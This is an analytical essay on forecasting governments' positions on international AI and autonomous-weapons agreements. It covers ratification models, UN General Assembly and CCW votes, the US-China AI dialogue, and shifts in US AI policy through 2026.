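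A treaty's design had no significant relationship with the gap between signing and ratification, though treaties with more verification mechanisms had slightly smaller gaps, which fits Kaplow's view that verification reassures members. This doesn't support the inference by Andersson Sundén and colleagues that tougher inspection does not shrink the membership of arms control treaties, because the gap includes only states that signed. A government that can't tolerate inspectors usually won't sign, so it isn't counted. Negotiators may also propose strict inspections mainly when they expect the parties to accept them. Counting mechanisms is a rough way to measure how strict verification is, since one surprise visit to a missile base is more intrusive than several exchanges of paperwork. The team did this work in a two-day research sprint, and its null result is better read as a reason to doubt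 that design explains ratification than as proof that design is irrelevant.

### Positions on banning autonomous weapons

Statistical methods have already reached military AI. One report tests whether six considerations predict a country's position on banning lethal autonomous weapons:

- whether the country is developing such weapons
- ethics and human rights
- military requirements
- public opinion
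- technical capabilities
- the potential for trade in the weapons

Only military requirements and technical capabilities correlated significantly with countries' positions. The report then combines significant variables in a multiple linear regression and uses it to predict the positions of countries that have not declared one.

The two significant factors are plausible, and they resemble Verdier's finding that threatened and wealthy countries were slower to give up the nuclear option. But the method is fragile. If none of the six considerations mattered and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the usual 5% level would still be 26% (1 − 0.95^6). A model will also look better than it is when an analyst picks variables because they fit a set of countries and then estimates their weights from the same countries. A consideration without a significant result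 may still matter in ways that a correlation can't detect. For instance, public opinion might strongly influence a few democracies and have no influence elsewhere.

The countries without a declared position are also unlikely to be a random sample. Some may be silent because they don't care, and others because an ally opposes a ban that their public wants. Weights estimated from countries that declared a position may not apply to either group.

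The model's predictions for undeclared countries can be partly checked against those countries' later votes on autonomous weapons in the UN General Assembly. However, a vote for talks is much weaker than support for a ban, so a yes vote doesn't necessarily disprove a prediction that a country opposes a ban. A fairer test would use only the countries that have since stated a position on a ban. The model would need to predict those positions more accurately than the simplest rule, which assigns each undeclared country the most common position among the other countries in its region.

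### From past members to new cases

A model that explains past treaty membership well can still be useless for forecasting. By the end of the period Verdier studied, 151 of his 157 countries had ratified, so predicting that every country would eventually join would have been right for 96% of them. Predicting when countries will ratify is harder. The largest effect on timing in Verdier's table is for the years 1991 to 2002, when the rate of ratification more than doubled, but a forecaster in 1990 could not have included a variable for the end of the Cold War. To test such a model's forecasts, an analyst would have to estimate it on data up to 1990 and compare its predictions with what happened next. Verdier's model would probably have predicted much slower ratification than actually occurred.

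Past behaviour can help to predict how a state will respond to a new treaty. Kaplow (2015) estimates states' preferences on non-proliferation from which of the regime's agreements they have joined, using item-response theory, a method that political scientists sometimes also use to analyse ideology in legislatures. In a common form of this method, the chance that a state joins is:

1/(1 + e^(−k(θ − b)))

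Here θ is how strongly the state supports the cause, b is how demanding the treaty is, and k is how sharply the treaty separates supporters from opponents. With k at 1, a state with a θ of 1 has an 88% chance of joining an easy treaty with a b of −1, but only a 12% chance of joining a hard one with a b of 3. An analyst can estimate θ from a state's record. But b is estimated from which states joined, so for an AI treaty that no state has joined yet, b is a guess. A state's support for nuclear non-proliferation may also be a poor guide to its position on AI, where the most affected parties include companies. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that a company, unlike an army, can move to a country with laxer rules.

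The NPT record covers thousands of decisions by states, but they all concern one treaty. Researchers can use it to study which kinds of countries joined sooner, but not to learn what would have happened with stricter inspections from the start. Verdier also leaves out the five recognised nuclear powers, so his results describe how other states responded to a bargain that the strongest powers had already made. Those results are of almost no use for predicting whether the United States and China would limit their own AI development.

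These studies are more useful for predicting what other countries would do if those two agreed. Scher and colleagues expect nearly all other states to follow. The NPT partly supports this, since most countries did join and the suppliers of nuclear technology had leverage over the reluctant ones. Advanced AI chips might provide the same kind of leverage that Canadian uranium did. But at the NPT's average rate of 12% a year, it takes about five and a half years for half of the remaining countries to ratify, which may be too slow for an AI agreement.

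## What governments have done with AI agreements since 2023

Since 2023, governments have voted on, signed or turned down more than a dozen texts on AI, so forecasters no longer have to rely entirely on evidence from nuclear treaties. Only one of these texts can legally bind a state. The others show whether a government was willing to support them publicly, which is a much smaller commitment than accepting a limit.

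### Votes on autonomous weapons

The most complete record comes from the UN General Assembly, which has voted on a resolution about autonomous weapons every year since 2023. The First Committee, which deals with disarmament and includes every member state, votes on each resolution in the autumn, and the full Assembly, or plenary, votes again in December. A state can attend one vote and miss the other, so the counts differ.

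| Year | First Committee (for, against, abstaining) | Plenary (for, against, abstaining) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164, 5, 8 | 152, 4, 11 |
| 2024 | 161, 3, 13 | 166, 3, 15 |
| 2025 | 156, 5, 8 | 164, 6, 7 |

The plenary figures come from the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023) and the official records of the same name for 2024 and 2025. The committee figures come from Human Rights Watch (2024) and from Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Both groups campaign for a treaty.

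From 2023 to 2025, support fell every year in the committee, while in the plenary it rose by 14 votes and then fell by two. The 2023 committee vote and the 2025 plenary vote had the same number in favour, so comparing them would hide these changes. In October 2026, 163 states backed a new resolution in the committee, seven more than the 156 in the 2025 committee vote. Comparing that figure with the plenary's 164 would wrongly suggest a fall of one.

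Even the plenary's rise in votes in favour in 2024 came from higher attendance, though Human Rights Watch (2024) took the result as a sign of "wide and growing state support". The 2023 vote took place three days before Christmas, and 26 states missed it. Eighteen of them voted in 2024, 17 in favour. Among the 166 states that voted in both years, the number in favour fell from 152 to 149.

A vote in favour also commits a state to very little. The 2023 resolution asked the UN secretary-general for a report, and the 2024 resolution set up consultations in New York. Neither started treaty negotiations. According to Human Rights Watch, the 2024 resolution left out negotiations because a few states, notably the United States, vigorously opposed them. The United States then voted for the resolution. Stop Killer Robots' *Will states take the next step in 2026?* reports that, as of November 2025,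 only 46 countries had stated that the draft under discussion was a sufficient basis for negotiating. The following month, 164 countries voted for the 2025 resolution.

### Testing the rule that states vote as before

The simplest baseline forecast is that each state votes as it did last time. The roll calls for 2023 and 2024 show that this rule was right for 153 of the 166 states that voted in both years, or 92%. The other 13 were:

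| Change from 2023 to 2024 | States |
|---|---|
| For to abstaining | Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Nicaragua, Poland, Romania, Ukraine |
| Abstaining to for | Madagascar, Niger, United Arab Emirates |
| Against to for | Mali |
| Against to abstaining | India |
| Abstaining to against | North Korea |

Predicting that every state would vote in favour would have been right for 149 of the same 166 states. Using each government's vote from the year before would have added only four correct predictions.

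The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the states that voted against or abstained in 2025. Four of them had voted differently in 2024. The United States and Burundi switched from voting for to voting against, Argentina from voting for to abstaining, and Israel from abstaining to voting against. Eight states that abstained in 2024, including India and Ukraine, are not on the list, so they either voted in favour or stayed away. So between four and 12 states changed their votes, and the rule was right for between 93% and 98% of the states that voted in both years.

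One state's vote cannot change the outcome when a resolution passes by 164 to 6. But autonomous weapons talks also take place in the CCW, where one state can block a text. Human Rights Watch identifies India, Israel, Russia and the United States as the states that have repeatedly done so. The rule was right about three of these four in 2024, when only India changed its vote. In 2025 it was right about Russia and wrong about the United States and Israel. It was also wrong about India, if India voted. Over the two years, the rule was therefore right in four cases out of eight, or four out of seven if India did not vote in 2025.

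Four states is a very small sample, but they are the ones a diplomat would most want to know about. Most of the 13 changes in 2024 came from states with little power over the outcome, such as Madagascar and Nicaragua. Reporting only the rule's overall accuracy would hide that it did little better than chance on the states that could stop a treaty.

The rule also assumes that states vote on the same proposal each year, but the 2025 resolution went further than the earlier ones by calling on the CCW's members to complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". A government could support a report in 2023 and oppose a step toward negotiations in 2025 without changing its mind.

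### The Geneva conference of November 2026

Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. In September 2026 their expert group agreed on the elements of a possible instrument but left open whether it would be legally binding. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* reports that the head of Stop Killer Robots accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text.

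The CCW's review conference, which meets every five years, began discussing the question in Geneva on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on a set of rules, according to an Associated Press story carried by WFTV. Before the conference, Human Rights Watch (2026) explained that campaigners wanted a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol within one year. Mother Jones reports that nearly 100 countries pushed for binding rules, while the Ukrainian news site LB.ua (2026), citing The Guardian, reports more than 100.

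The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments. Russia's procedural objections also led to the cancellation of several formal meetings, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The members agreed to a compromise early on 21 November after negotiating overnight. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the expert group has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding.

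The convention has 128 parties, and about 100 states wanted binding rules. If nearly all of those states are parties, the median party wanted binding rules too, so a median voter forecast that gave every state equal weight would have wrongly predicted a mandate for a binding treaty. A forecast based on the consensus rule would have been much more accurate, since the members went only as far as the least willing of them would accept.

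But the least willing states accepted more than their votes in New York suggested. The United States, Russia and Israel had voted against the 2025 resolution, which asked the CCW to complete the elements of an instrument. None of them stopped the expert group from doing so in September or blocked the new mandate in November. An analyst who took their votes as a sign of a coming veto would have wrongly predicted a complete breakdown.

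Whether the conference counts as a success depends on how the forecaster worded the question. A forecast that the CCW would agree to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons was correct, but a forecast that it would agree to negotiate a binding treaty was not. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible. The head of one advocacy group said the result put the issue off for two more years.

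Supporters of a treaty don't have to wait for consensus. Stop Killer Robots (2026) points to Article 8 of the convention, under which any party can propose a new protocol. If a majority of the parties (at least 65) agree, the UN convenes a negotiating conference open to all states. Supporters seem to have that majority. But they can't make the United States or Russia join the resulting treaty, so whether a treaty will exist by 2030 and whether the leading military powers will belong to it are separate forecasts.

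### Summits, declarations and one convention

Governments have also endorsed political declarations on military AI. About 60 countries, including the United States and China, supported a "call to action" at a summit in The Hague in February 2023. A similar number endorsed a more detailed "blueprint for action" in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and the United States and China both refused. Britain signed all three. India endorsed neither of the first two, and the organisers kept Russia out because of its invasion of Ukraine.

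The United States issued the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. More than 50 countries have endorsed it, including Britain but not China, Russia or India. It sets out good practice, such as testing systems and training the people who use them.

The signatories have changed even more at the general AI summits. The United States and Britain signed the declarations at Bletchley Park in 2023 and Seoul in 2024, refused to sign in Paris in 2025, and endorsed the next one in New Delhi in 2026. China signed the declarations at Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi but did not sign the ministers' statement in Seoul. India signed every time. A forecaster who expected the United States and Britain to repeat their previous decision would have been wrong about both countries in Paris and in New Delhi.

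The only legally binding text is the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which opened for signature in September 2024. The United States and Britain signed it on the first day. The convention excludes national defence and doesn't require parties to apply it to activities that protect national security, so even if every state joined, that would be almost no evidence of whether states are willing to limit weapons.

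In a joint statement in Lima in November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was not a treaty and included no way to check compliance.

### The US-China dialogue

After Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the US and Chinese governments published nearly identical accounts of their planned dialogue and incident channel. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026". The Chinese text called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and said "in November 2026".

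Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the agreement's American name doesn't mean that the two countries agreed to discuss superintelligence as researchers use the term. China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

On 11 November the two governments were still establishing the channel. Sputnik reports that Bessent, the American treasury secretary, also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. It wasn't clear from his remarks whether the November exchange had already taken place. A forecast that the two would announce a dialogue has come true, but one that they would have a working channel has not yet.

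The AI agreement was part of an eight-point package that also included a $30 billion reciprocal tariff reduction. Either side may therefore have agreed to talk about AI partly for the sake of trade, which is hard to capture in a model that places each government on a single scale for AI. Stokman's model allows for this because governments in it trade concessions across issues, but an analyst would have to know in advance which issues the leaders would combine.

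Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said at a panel that the summit's results may be close to the most the relationship allows, VOA reports. He thinks cooperation is harder because China is behind in AI but close enough to believe it can catch up. If he is right, the dialogue will produce no limits on either country's AI development, a prediction that can be checked in a few years.

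### The record by state

The table shows what the five governments did. "For or absent" means that the UN's summary doesn't list the state as voting against or abstaining.

| Instrument | Legally binding? | United States | China | Russia | United Kingdom | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN vote on autonomous weapons, 2023 | No | For | Abstained | Against | For | Against |
| UN vote on autonomous weapons, 2024 | No | For | Abstained | Against | For | Abstained |
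| UN vote on autonomous weapons, 2025 | No | Against | Abstained | Against | For or absent | For or absent |
| UN vote on military AI, 2025 | No | Against | For or absent | Against | For or absent | For or absent |
| UN vote on AI in nuclear command, 2025 | No | Against | Not against | Against | Against | Not against |
| CCW mandate on autonomous weapons, 2026 | Future instrument may be | Opposed binding rules, did not block | Did not block | Opposed binding rules, did not block | Did not block | Did not block |
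| Military AI summits, 2023, 2024 and 2026 | No | Endorsed 2023 and 2024 | Endorsed 2023 | Excluded | Endorsed all | Did not endorse 2023 or 2024 |
| US political declaration, 2023 | No | Issued it | Not endorsed | Not endorsed | Endorsed | Not endorsed |
| General AI summits, 2023 to 2026 | No | All but 2025 | All but 2024 | None from 2023 to 2025 | All but 2025 | All |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Yes, for states that ratify | Signed | Not signed | Not signed | Signed | Not signed |
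| Biden-Xi statement, 2024 | No | Joined | Joined | Not involved | Not involved | Not involved |
| US-China dialogue, 2026 | No | Joined | Joined | Not involved | Not involved | Not involved |

### What would have predicted the refusals

Military capability only partly predicts how states vote on the autonomous weapons resolutions. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel all have advanced weapons programmes, and all have opposed or abstained on at least one of the resolutions. This fits the statistical finding that positions on a ban correlate with military requirements and technical capabilities. But Britain, France and South Korea are also capable, and all three voted in favour in 2023 and 2024, while Burundi, which is not, voted against in 2025. Capability also can't explain why the United States voted in favour in 2024 and against a year later, since it was just as strong both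 times.

Alliances with the United States predict even less. The United States voted in favour in 2024 and reversed its position in 2025, but none of its 31 NATO allies switched with it. All but Poland and Türkiye either voted in favour in 2025 or missed the vote, and those two had already abstained in 2024. At the Paris summit, Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign, but France, Germany, Canada and Japan signed.

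Ties to Russia predict votes somewhat better. Belarus has voted with Russia every year, and North Korea moved from abstaining to voting against in December 2024, six months after signing a defence treaty with Moscow. However, Mali, whose military government relies on Russian fighters, switched from voting against to voting for that December.

The 2024 abstentions are harder to explain. Six of the seven states that stopped voting in favour were Ukraine and five NATO members that border Russia or Ukraine. A wish among states close to the war to keep their options open would not by itself explain this, because the other four NATO members that border Russia or Ukraine (Finland, Norway, Slovakia and Hungary) kept voting in favour. By 2025 only Poland was still abstaining, and LB.ua lists Ukraine among the countries that supported or would accept a binding protocol at the Geneva conference.

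Russia's stated positions predicted its votes well, since its delegate announced the votes in advance, but they predicted its conduct less well. According to UN General Assembly records, the delegate told the First Committee in 2023 that the resolution aimed to undermine the CCW's expert group. Three years later that group had produced an agreed text for the CCW, but Russia spent the conference holding up the proceedings.

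The United States opposed treaty negotiations throughout. An analyst relying on that position would have correctly predicted its vote in 2025 and, more importantly, its behaviour in Geneva in 2026, but would have wrongly expected it to vote against in 2023 and 2024. On military AI more broadly, the United States voted for a resolution in 2024 and against the next one in 2025, objecting that the text could lead to a "global governance regime", according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*.

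A state's declared principles can mislead forecasters, and the clearest example is a vote on nuclear weapons. In 2022 Britain, France and the United States told the other members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that they would keep humans in control of decisions about using nuclear weapons. In December 2025 all three voted against a General Assembly text demanding human control over nuclear command systems that include AI. The text passed by 118 votes to nine, with 44 abstentions. The three countries may have objected to the Assembly telling them what to do, or to other parts of the text, but an analyst who relied on their declared policy would have wrongly predicted that they would vote for it.

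None of the three predictors works well on its own. A government's stated position seems to be the best of them for predicting whether it will accept binding rules, but a poor one for acts that require no concessions, such as votes and summit declarations.

### Why the record says so little about compliance

Forecasters can now test predictions about voting and signing against hundreds of decisions by states. They have almost no cases for testing predictions about compliance with limits on AI, because governments have agreed to so few limits. The 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons "encouraged" states to hold further exchanges, so no government can be shown to have violated it. Biden and Xi's promise to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons is more definite, but outsiders cannot inspect how either country would make that decision. Obligations under the Council of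 Europe convention concern rights and the rule of law, so a breach would be evidence about domestic regulation rather than arms control.

The remaining promises are about procedure. The General Assembly decided in 2025 to hold exchanges on military AI in Geneva, the United States and China promised to meet by November 2026, and the CCW's experts have until 2028 to produce an instrument. Each can succeed or fail by a known date. But a government gains almost nothing by skipping a meeting, whereas it might gain a lot by secretly training a banned AI model. Attendance records therefore can't test the models of cheating, which depend on how much a government gains by cheating and how likely it is to be caught.

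Meanwhile, armies are using AI in weapons without a treaty that specifically covers it. Mother Jones reports that many drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine carry AI that takes over for the last 500 metres of the approach to a target. International humanitarian law applies to such weapons, but *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (News, 2026) notes that public information does not always show how much humans were involved in a particular attack. If a treaty required a person to approve each target, a drone might be legal if its operator chose the target before the AI took over, but not if the drone chose its own. Someone examining the wreckage might be unable to tell whether the operator or the drone had chosen the target.

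## When governments' preferences change

Bargaining models and game models usually hold a government's preferences fixed over the forecast period. This was reasonable for a European dispute over car emissions, but it is riskier for AI because a treaty could take years to negotiate and preferences may change in that time. In 2026, the American government dropped a planned order on testing new AI models and issued a weaker one 12 days later.

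### Preferences over outcomes and over policies

A government can reverse its policy without changing what it wants. Its outcome preferences are its ranking of possible results, such as a safe lead over its rival or a catastrophe, and its policy preferences are its ranking of possible actions, such as signing a treaty or refusing. The second ranking depends on which results the government believes each action will lead to, so it can change when those beliefs change.

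The invented government in the earlier example valued a treaty its rival keeps at 80, a treaty its rival breaks at 10, and staying out at 50. When it is 60% confident that its rival will keep the treaty, joining is worth 52, so it joins. If that confidence falls to 30%, joining is worth only 31 and it stays out, even though it values the three outcomes the same as before.

A game model can capture this change because it works out the policy from outcomes. A bargaining model starts from each actor's position, which is already a policy preference, so if new intelligence makes a government less willing to accept limits, the analyst has to ask the experts for a new score.

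An analyst who explains a government's reversal by a change in its beliefs needs evidence of that change other than the decision itself. Without such evidence, an expected-utility model can fit any decision, because the analyst can say that the government's confidence was above the break-even point of 57% if it signs and had fallen below it if it refuses.

An analyst can guard against this in two ways. One is to write down in advance which discoveries would change the government's mind, and by how much. The other is to check other decisions that the same belief should affect. A government that has come to fear Chinese cheating should be spending more on watching Chinese data centres, and one that has come to fear losing control of AI should be testing its own companies' models more strictly.

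### New evidence of danger or value

Suppose an accident convinces the two equal states in Roussel and colleagues' game that losing control of AI would be twice as bad as they had thought. The harm from losing control (C) rises from 1 to 2, past the threshold of 1.59 above which each state would pause if the other did. An agreement that was impossible before the accident is now possible, though the states may still race if they distrust each other.

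C may rise because the government has learned that the damage would be greater, which is a change of beliefs, or because it cares more about damage it already expected, which is a change of aims. The accident could also leave C unchanged and change the perceived risk. If C stays at 1 but the states come to think that racing carries a 25% risk of catastrophe instead of 15%, the threshold falls from 1.59 to about 0.84, and again each would match a pause. An analyst who sees a government become more willing to pause can't tell from that alone whether C or the perceived risk changed. Roussel and colleagues treat C as an objective quantity and leave each state's own belief about it to future work.

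Evidence that an AI system is dangerous is often also evidence that it is valuable. A system that can break into banks threatens a country's own banks but is useful to its spies. Suppose a new model raises C from 0.7 to 1.2. If the winner's advantage (W) stays at 0.7, C crosses the threshold of 0.81 and the states can agree to pause. If the model also raises W to 1, the threshold rises to 1.59, which is above C, and both states keep racing even though they see more danger than before.

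Some historical evidence suggests that fear changes policy. Finke (2026) argues in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that governments accepted nuclear inspections, which they might otherwise have thought too expensive or intrusive, because they believed nuclear war was an unacceptable risk. President John F. Kennedy reportedly put the chance of the Cuban missile crisis ending in nuclear war at one in three or higher. India's 1974 nuclear test prompted Nixon's review of non-proliferation policy. These cases followed a crisis and an explosion, and nobody knows whether an AI laboratory's warning about its own model would have the same effect.

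### A shift in who leads

A government may also change its policy because it has moved ahead or fallen behind. Suppose C stays at 2 for both states. If they are equal, each would match the other's pause. Once one state's chance of winning rises above about 58%, the other is no longer willing to match its pause. At 88%, the leader pauses whatever its rival does, while the trailing state races. So a government whose aims and fears never change could support a pause one year and reject it the next because a rival had released a better model. Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months, short enough for this to be a practical concern.

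The American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty shows how hard it is to isolate this cause. The 1972 treaty limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles, which left both countries open to retaliation and gave them less reason to strike first. President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001, and the United States left in June 2002. In a statement quoted by Finke, Bush said the treaty "hinders our government's ability to develop ways to protect our people" from future missile attacks by terrorists or rogue states. He also cited the collapse of the Soviet Union.

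If Bush's explanation is right, American aims were the same in 2001 as in 1972. In both years the United States wanted to avoid a nuclear attack, but by 2001 it had come to believe that the most likely attacker was a small state it might not be able to deter. An expected-utility model could have accounted for this change in belief if someone had recorded American estimates of the North Korean threat before the decision.

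But Bill Clinton had seen much of the same evidence, including North Korea's 1998 rocket launch over Japan, and in September 2000 he left the decision on deploying a national missile defence to his successor. Bush had campaigned for missile defence before the September 2001 attacks made terrorism the central issue. The change of president therefore probably mattered at least as much as the change in the threat. A forecaster who predicted every year that the United States would stay in the treaty would have been right for nearly three decades.

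### A new leader or coalition

Political scientists have tried to identify which leaders are likely to take a different course. Michael Horowitz and Allan Stam (2014) studied more than 2,500 heads of state from 1875 to 2004 and found that those most likely to start military disputes were former rebels and leaders who had served in the military but not in combat. Matthew Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2015) found that former rebels were also more likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

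These findings are useful to forecasters because leaders' biographies are public when they take office, whereas their beliefs have to be inferred. But the findings are averages, and leaders don't come to power at random. A country that feels threatened may both choose a former officer and get into more disputes, in which case the officer's background explains less than it seems to. Neither study concerns AI, and no leader's career so far shows how he or she would respond to a dangerous AI model.

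A simpler approach is to count elections. The United States left the Paris climate agreement under Trump, rejoined under Biden and gave notice again when Trump returned. According to Finke, no other party has withdrawn. Suppose that each presidential election has a 30% chance of producing a president who would abandon an AI treaty. The chance that at least one of the next two elections produces such a president is 1 − 0.7^2, or 51%. A forecast of whether the United States will comply for a decade therefore depends partly on who is likely to win its elections.

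### Interests created by deployment

Once an army or a company depends on an AI system, it has a reason to resist limits that it might have accepted earlier. In February 2026 the American defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Anthropic to remove its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance or lose a $200 million contract, according to Tom's Hardware's *White House reportedly considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release* (2026). Anthropic refused. Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk. The Pentagon would presumably oppose the same restrictions in a treaty. However, it may have opposed them before it used any of Anthropic's models, so the dispute doesn't prove that using the models caused its opposition.

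In China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), the student Charlie Andrade makes a commercial version of the argument. American tariffs and export controls had to constrain about 50,000 exporters, who found ways around them. Frontier AI still involves perhaps two dozen organisations in the United States and China, so Andrade thinks a rule negotiated now would bind them, but one negotiated in five years might not. Chinese laboratories are already selling access to their models in Southeast Asia and the Middle East. Andrade is probably right that a few companies are easier to monitor than thousands, but they may also be better at lobbying, since each can speak directly to a president.

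Ukraine doesn't fit this view well. It uses AI-guided drones in a war for its survival, yet LB.ua reported that it was open to a protocol on autonomous weapons. It may have expected such a protocol to leave its own drones unrestricted, or to restrict Russia more. Either way, an analyst couldn't have inferred its position from its use of the weapons.

Psychology gives another reason to expect deployment to harden positions. According to Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory (1979), people judge results as gains or losses from a reference point. In one experiment, 80% of participants preferred a certain gain of 3,000 to an 80% chance of gaining 4,000. When the same sums were losses, 92% preferred the gamble. Kahneman and Tversky later estimated that a loss counts for about 2.25 times as much as a gain of the same size.

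Apply that figure, without the theory's other adjustments, to the government with values of 80, 10 and 50. If it takes the present race (50) as its reference point, the treaty offers a 60% chance of gaining 30 and a 40% chance of losing 40:

0.6 × 30 − 2.25 × 0.4 × 40 = −18

The government refuses a treaty it would join if it maximised ordinary expected utility, because it would need to be 75% confident that its rival will comply, instead of 57%. If it has already lived under the treaty for years, however, it regards 80 as normal. Leaving then means a certain loss of 30, while staying means a 40% chance of losing 70, or 28 on average, so it stays. The government would thus refuse to leave a treaty that it would have refused to join, even though its beliefs are the same in both cases.

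If leaders think this way, states will find it easier to agree on limits before a system is in use than afterwards. But the participants in these experiments were individuals choosing between hypothetical sums, and governments have staff whose job is to calculate gains and losses. The political scientist Jack Levy (1997) also stressed how hard it is to establish a leader's reference point. An analyst who chooses it after seeing the decision can find one that fits almost any outcome.

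### American policy from 2023 to December 2026

The United States provides the best test of these explanations, because its policy on AI has turned several times in three years.

Biden's executive order of October 2023 required AI companies to share safety test results with the government. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025, as Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?* recounts. The two presidents' aims differed less than this reversal suggests. Both wanted to stay ahead of China, but they disagreed about whether safety rules would get in the way. Roussel and colleagues count Biden's order among their signs that governments increasingly fear losing control, but its revocation suggests that this fear doesn't rise steadily.

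The White House's preferences changed again under the same president, and by May 2026 it was considering a formal review of new models before their release. Tina Nguyen of The Verge, quoted in The Week's *AI*, gave three causes. The hacking abilities of Anthropic's new Mythos model had alarmed national security officials, other countries had begun to write their own rules, and the investor David Sacks had lost his job as Trump's AI adviser in March. Because beliefs and personnel changed within weeks of each other, we can't be sure whether the White House would have considered a review if Sacks had stayed.

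Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May. It would have asked companies to give the government up to 90 days of access to their most powerful models before release, without requiring licences. Sacks reportedly called that morning to warn that the order would slow innovation and hurt the country in its race with China, and Trump cancelled the signing. *The AI Safety Executive Order That Wasn't* (Lee, 2026) concluded that the administration's permissive attitude had prevailed over the evidence from Mythos. Four days after Lee's article appeared, Trump issued an order that asked for up to 30 days of access. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) called this a fundamental shift from the earlier hands-off approach.

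The two orders could differ even if nobody's preferences changed. The first draft asked for 90 days and companies reportedly pushed for 14, so the 30 days in the second look like a compromise that gave companies most of what they wanted. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* reports that Sacks called the shorter period "a game changer" because laboratories could comply without delaying their releases. A bargaining model with fixed preferences might have predicted this outcome better than a theory in which preferences change.

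Adam Thierer, a critic of AI regulation, offered a less flattering explanation. In R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), he said that the administration's priorities had apparently shifted to "first and foremost taking down Anthropic". The Pentagon's dispute with the company makes this believable, but Curi's *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (2026) reports that the government has since reviewed models from OpenAI and Google as well. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the White House finalised the testing rules in August without publishing them, so outsiders can't use them to settle the matter.

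The US government still aimed to win in AI and still disliked binding rules after several announcements in September 2026 that could pass for a change of course. Trump and Xi agreed on their dialogue and incident channel, but Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 29 September he signed an order that changed only wording: it replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The same day, the White House unveiled a safety accord that added promises by AI companies, and the vice-president praised the administration's preference for working with companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence'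 executive order and industry accord*.

Trump then set up a task force to reconcile his divided officials. According to Curi, the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, encourage some oversight, while Sacks and the Pentagon's Emil Michael worry that it could slow development or reduce competition. Scott Kupor, who co-chairs the task force, said there was "no daylight" between the president and anyone else, because "we need to win". Both accounts can be true, because the factions want the same outcome but disagree about policy. The policy could therefore reverse if one faction lost influence, even if every official's stated aim stayed the same.

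In November Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. That goes further than the 2024 Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the meeting includes the agreement, so for now it is safest not to treat it as a firm commitment. Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit on 19 November that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, but said its "bad elements" needed careful management, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026).

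By December, the September accord at least had deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal monitoring team by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. Those deadlines will test whether the companies keep their commitments, but they are little evidence of whether the US government would accept a limit that also bound China.

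Over these three years, beliefs and advisers seem to explain most of the change in US policy on domestic testing. American opposition to binding international limits changed much less. A single score for "US support for AI safety" would have combined the two.

### Two years of talks and the speed of AI

AI systems may be very different by the time the CCW's experts finish their two-year mandate on autonomous weapons. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of tasks by how long a skilled person would need, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated that this length had doubled every 196 days since 2019, and every 89 days since 2024. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gave a doubling time of 4.2 months for the length of tasks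 that models complete 80% of the time.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Doublings in two years | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, since 2019 | 196 days | 3.7 | 13 times |
| UK AI Security Institute | 4.2 months | 5.7 | 52 times |
| METR, since 2024 | 89 days | 8.2 | About 290 times |

Even the slowest of these rates would let a model take on tasks 13 times as long by the end of the mandate. AI wouldn't become 13 times as useful to an army, because the tasks are mostly done on computers, and a drone's usefulness also depends on its sensors, its battery and the enemy's jamming. METR has warned that its tests can't reliably measure models that can do tasks longer than 16 hours, so the latest rate is uncertain. But governments that set their positions in 2026 will have different weapons in mind when they judge a text in 2028.

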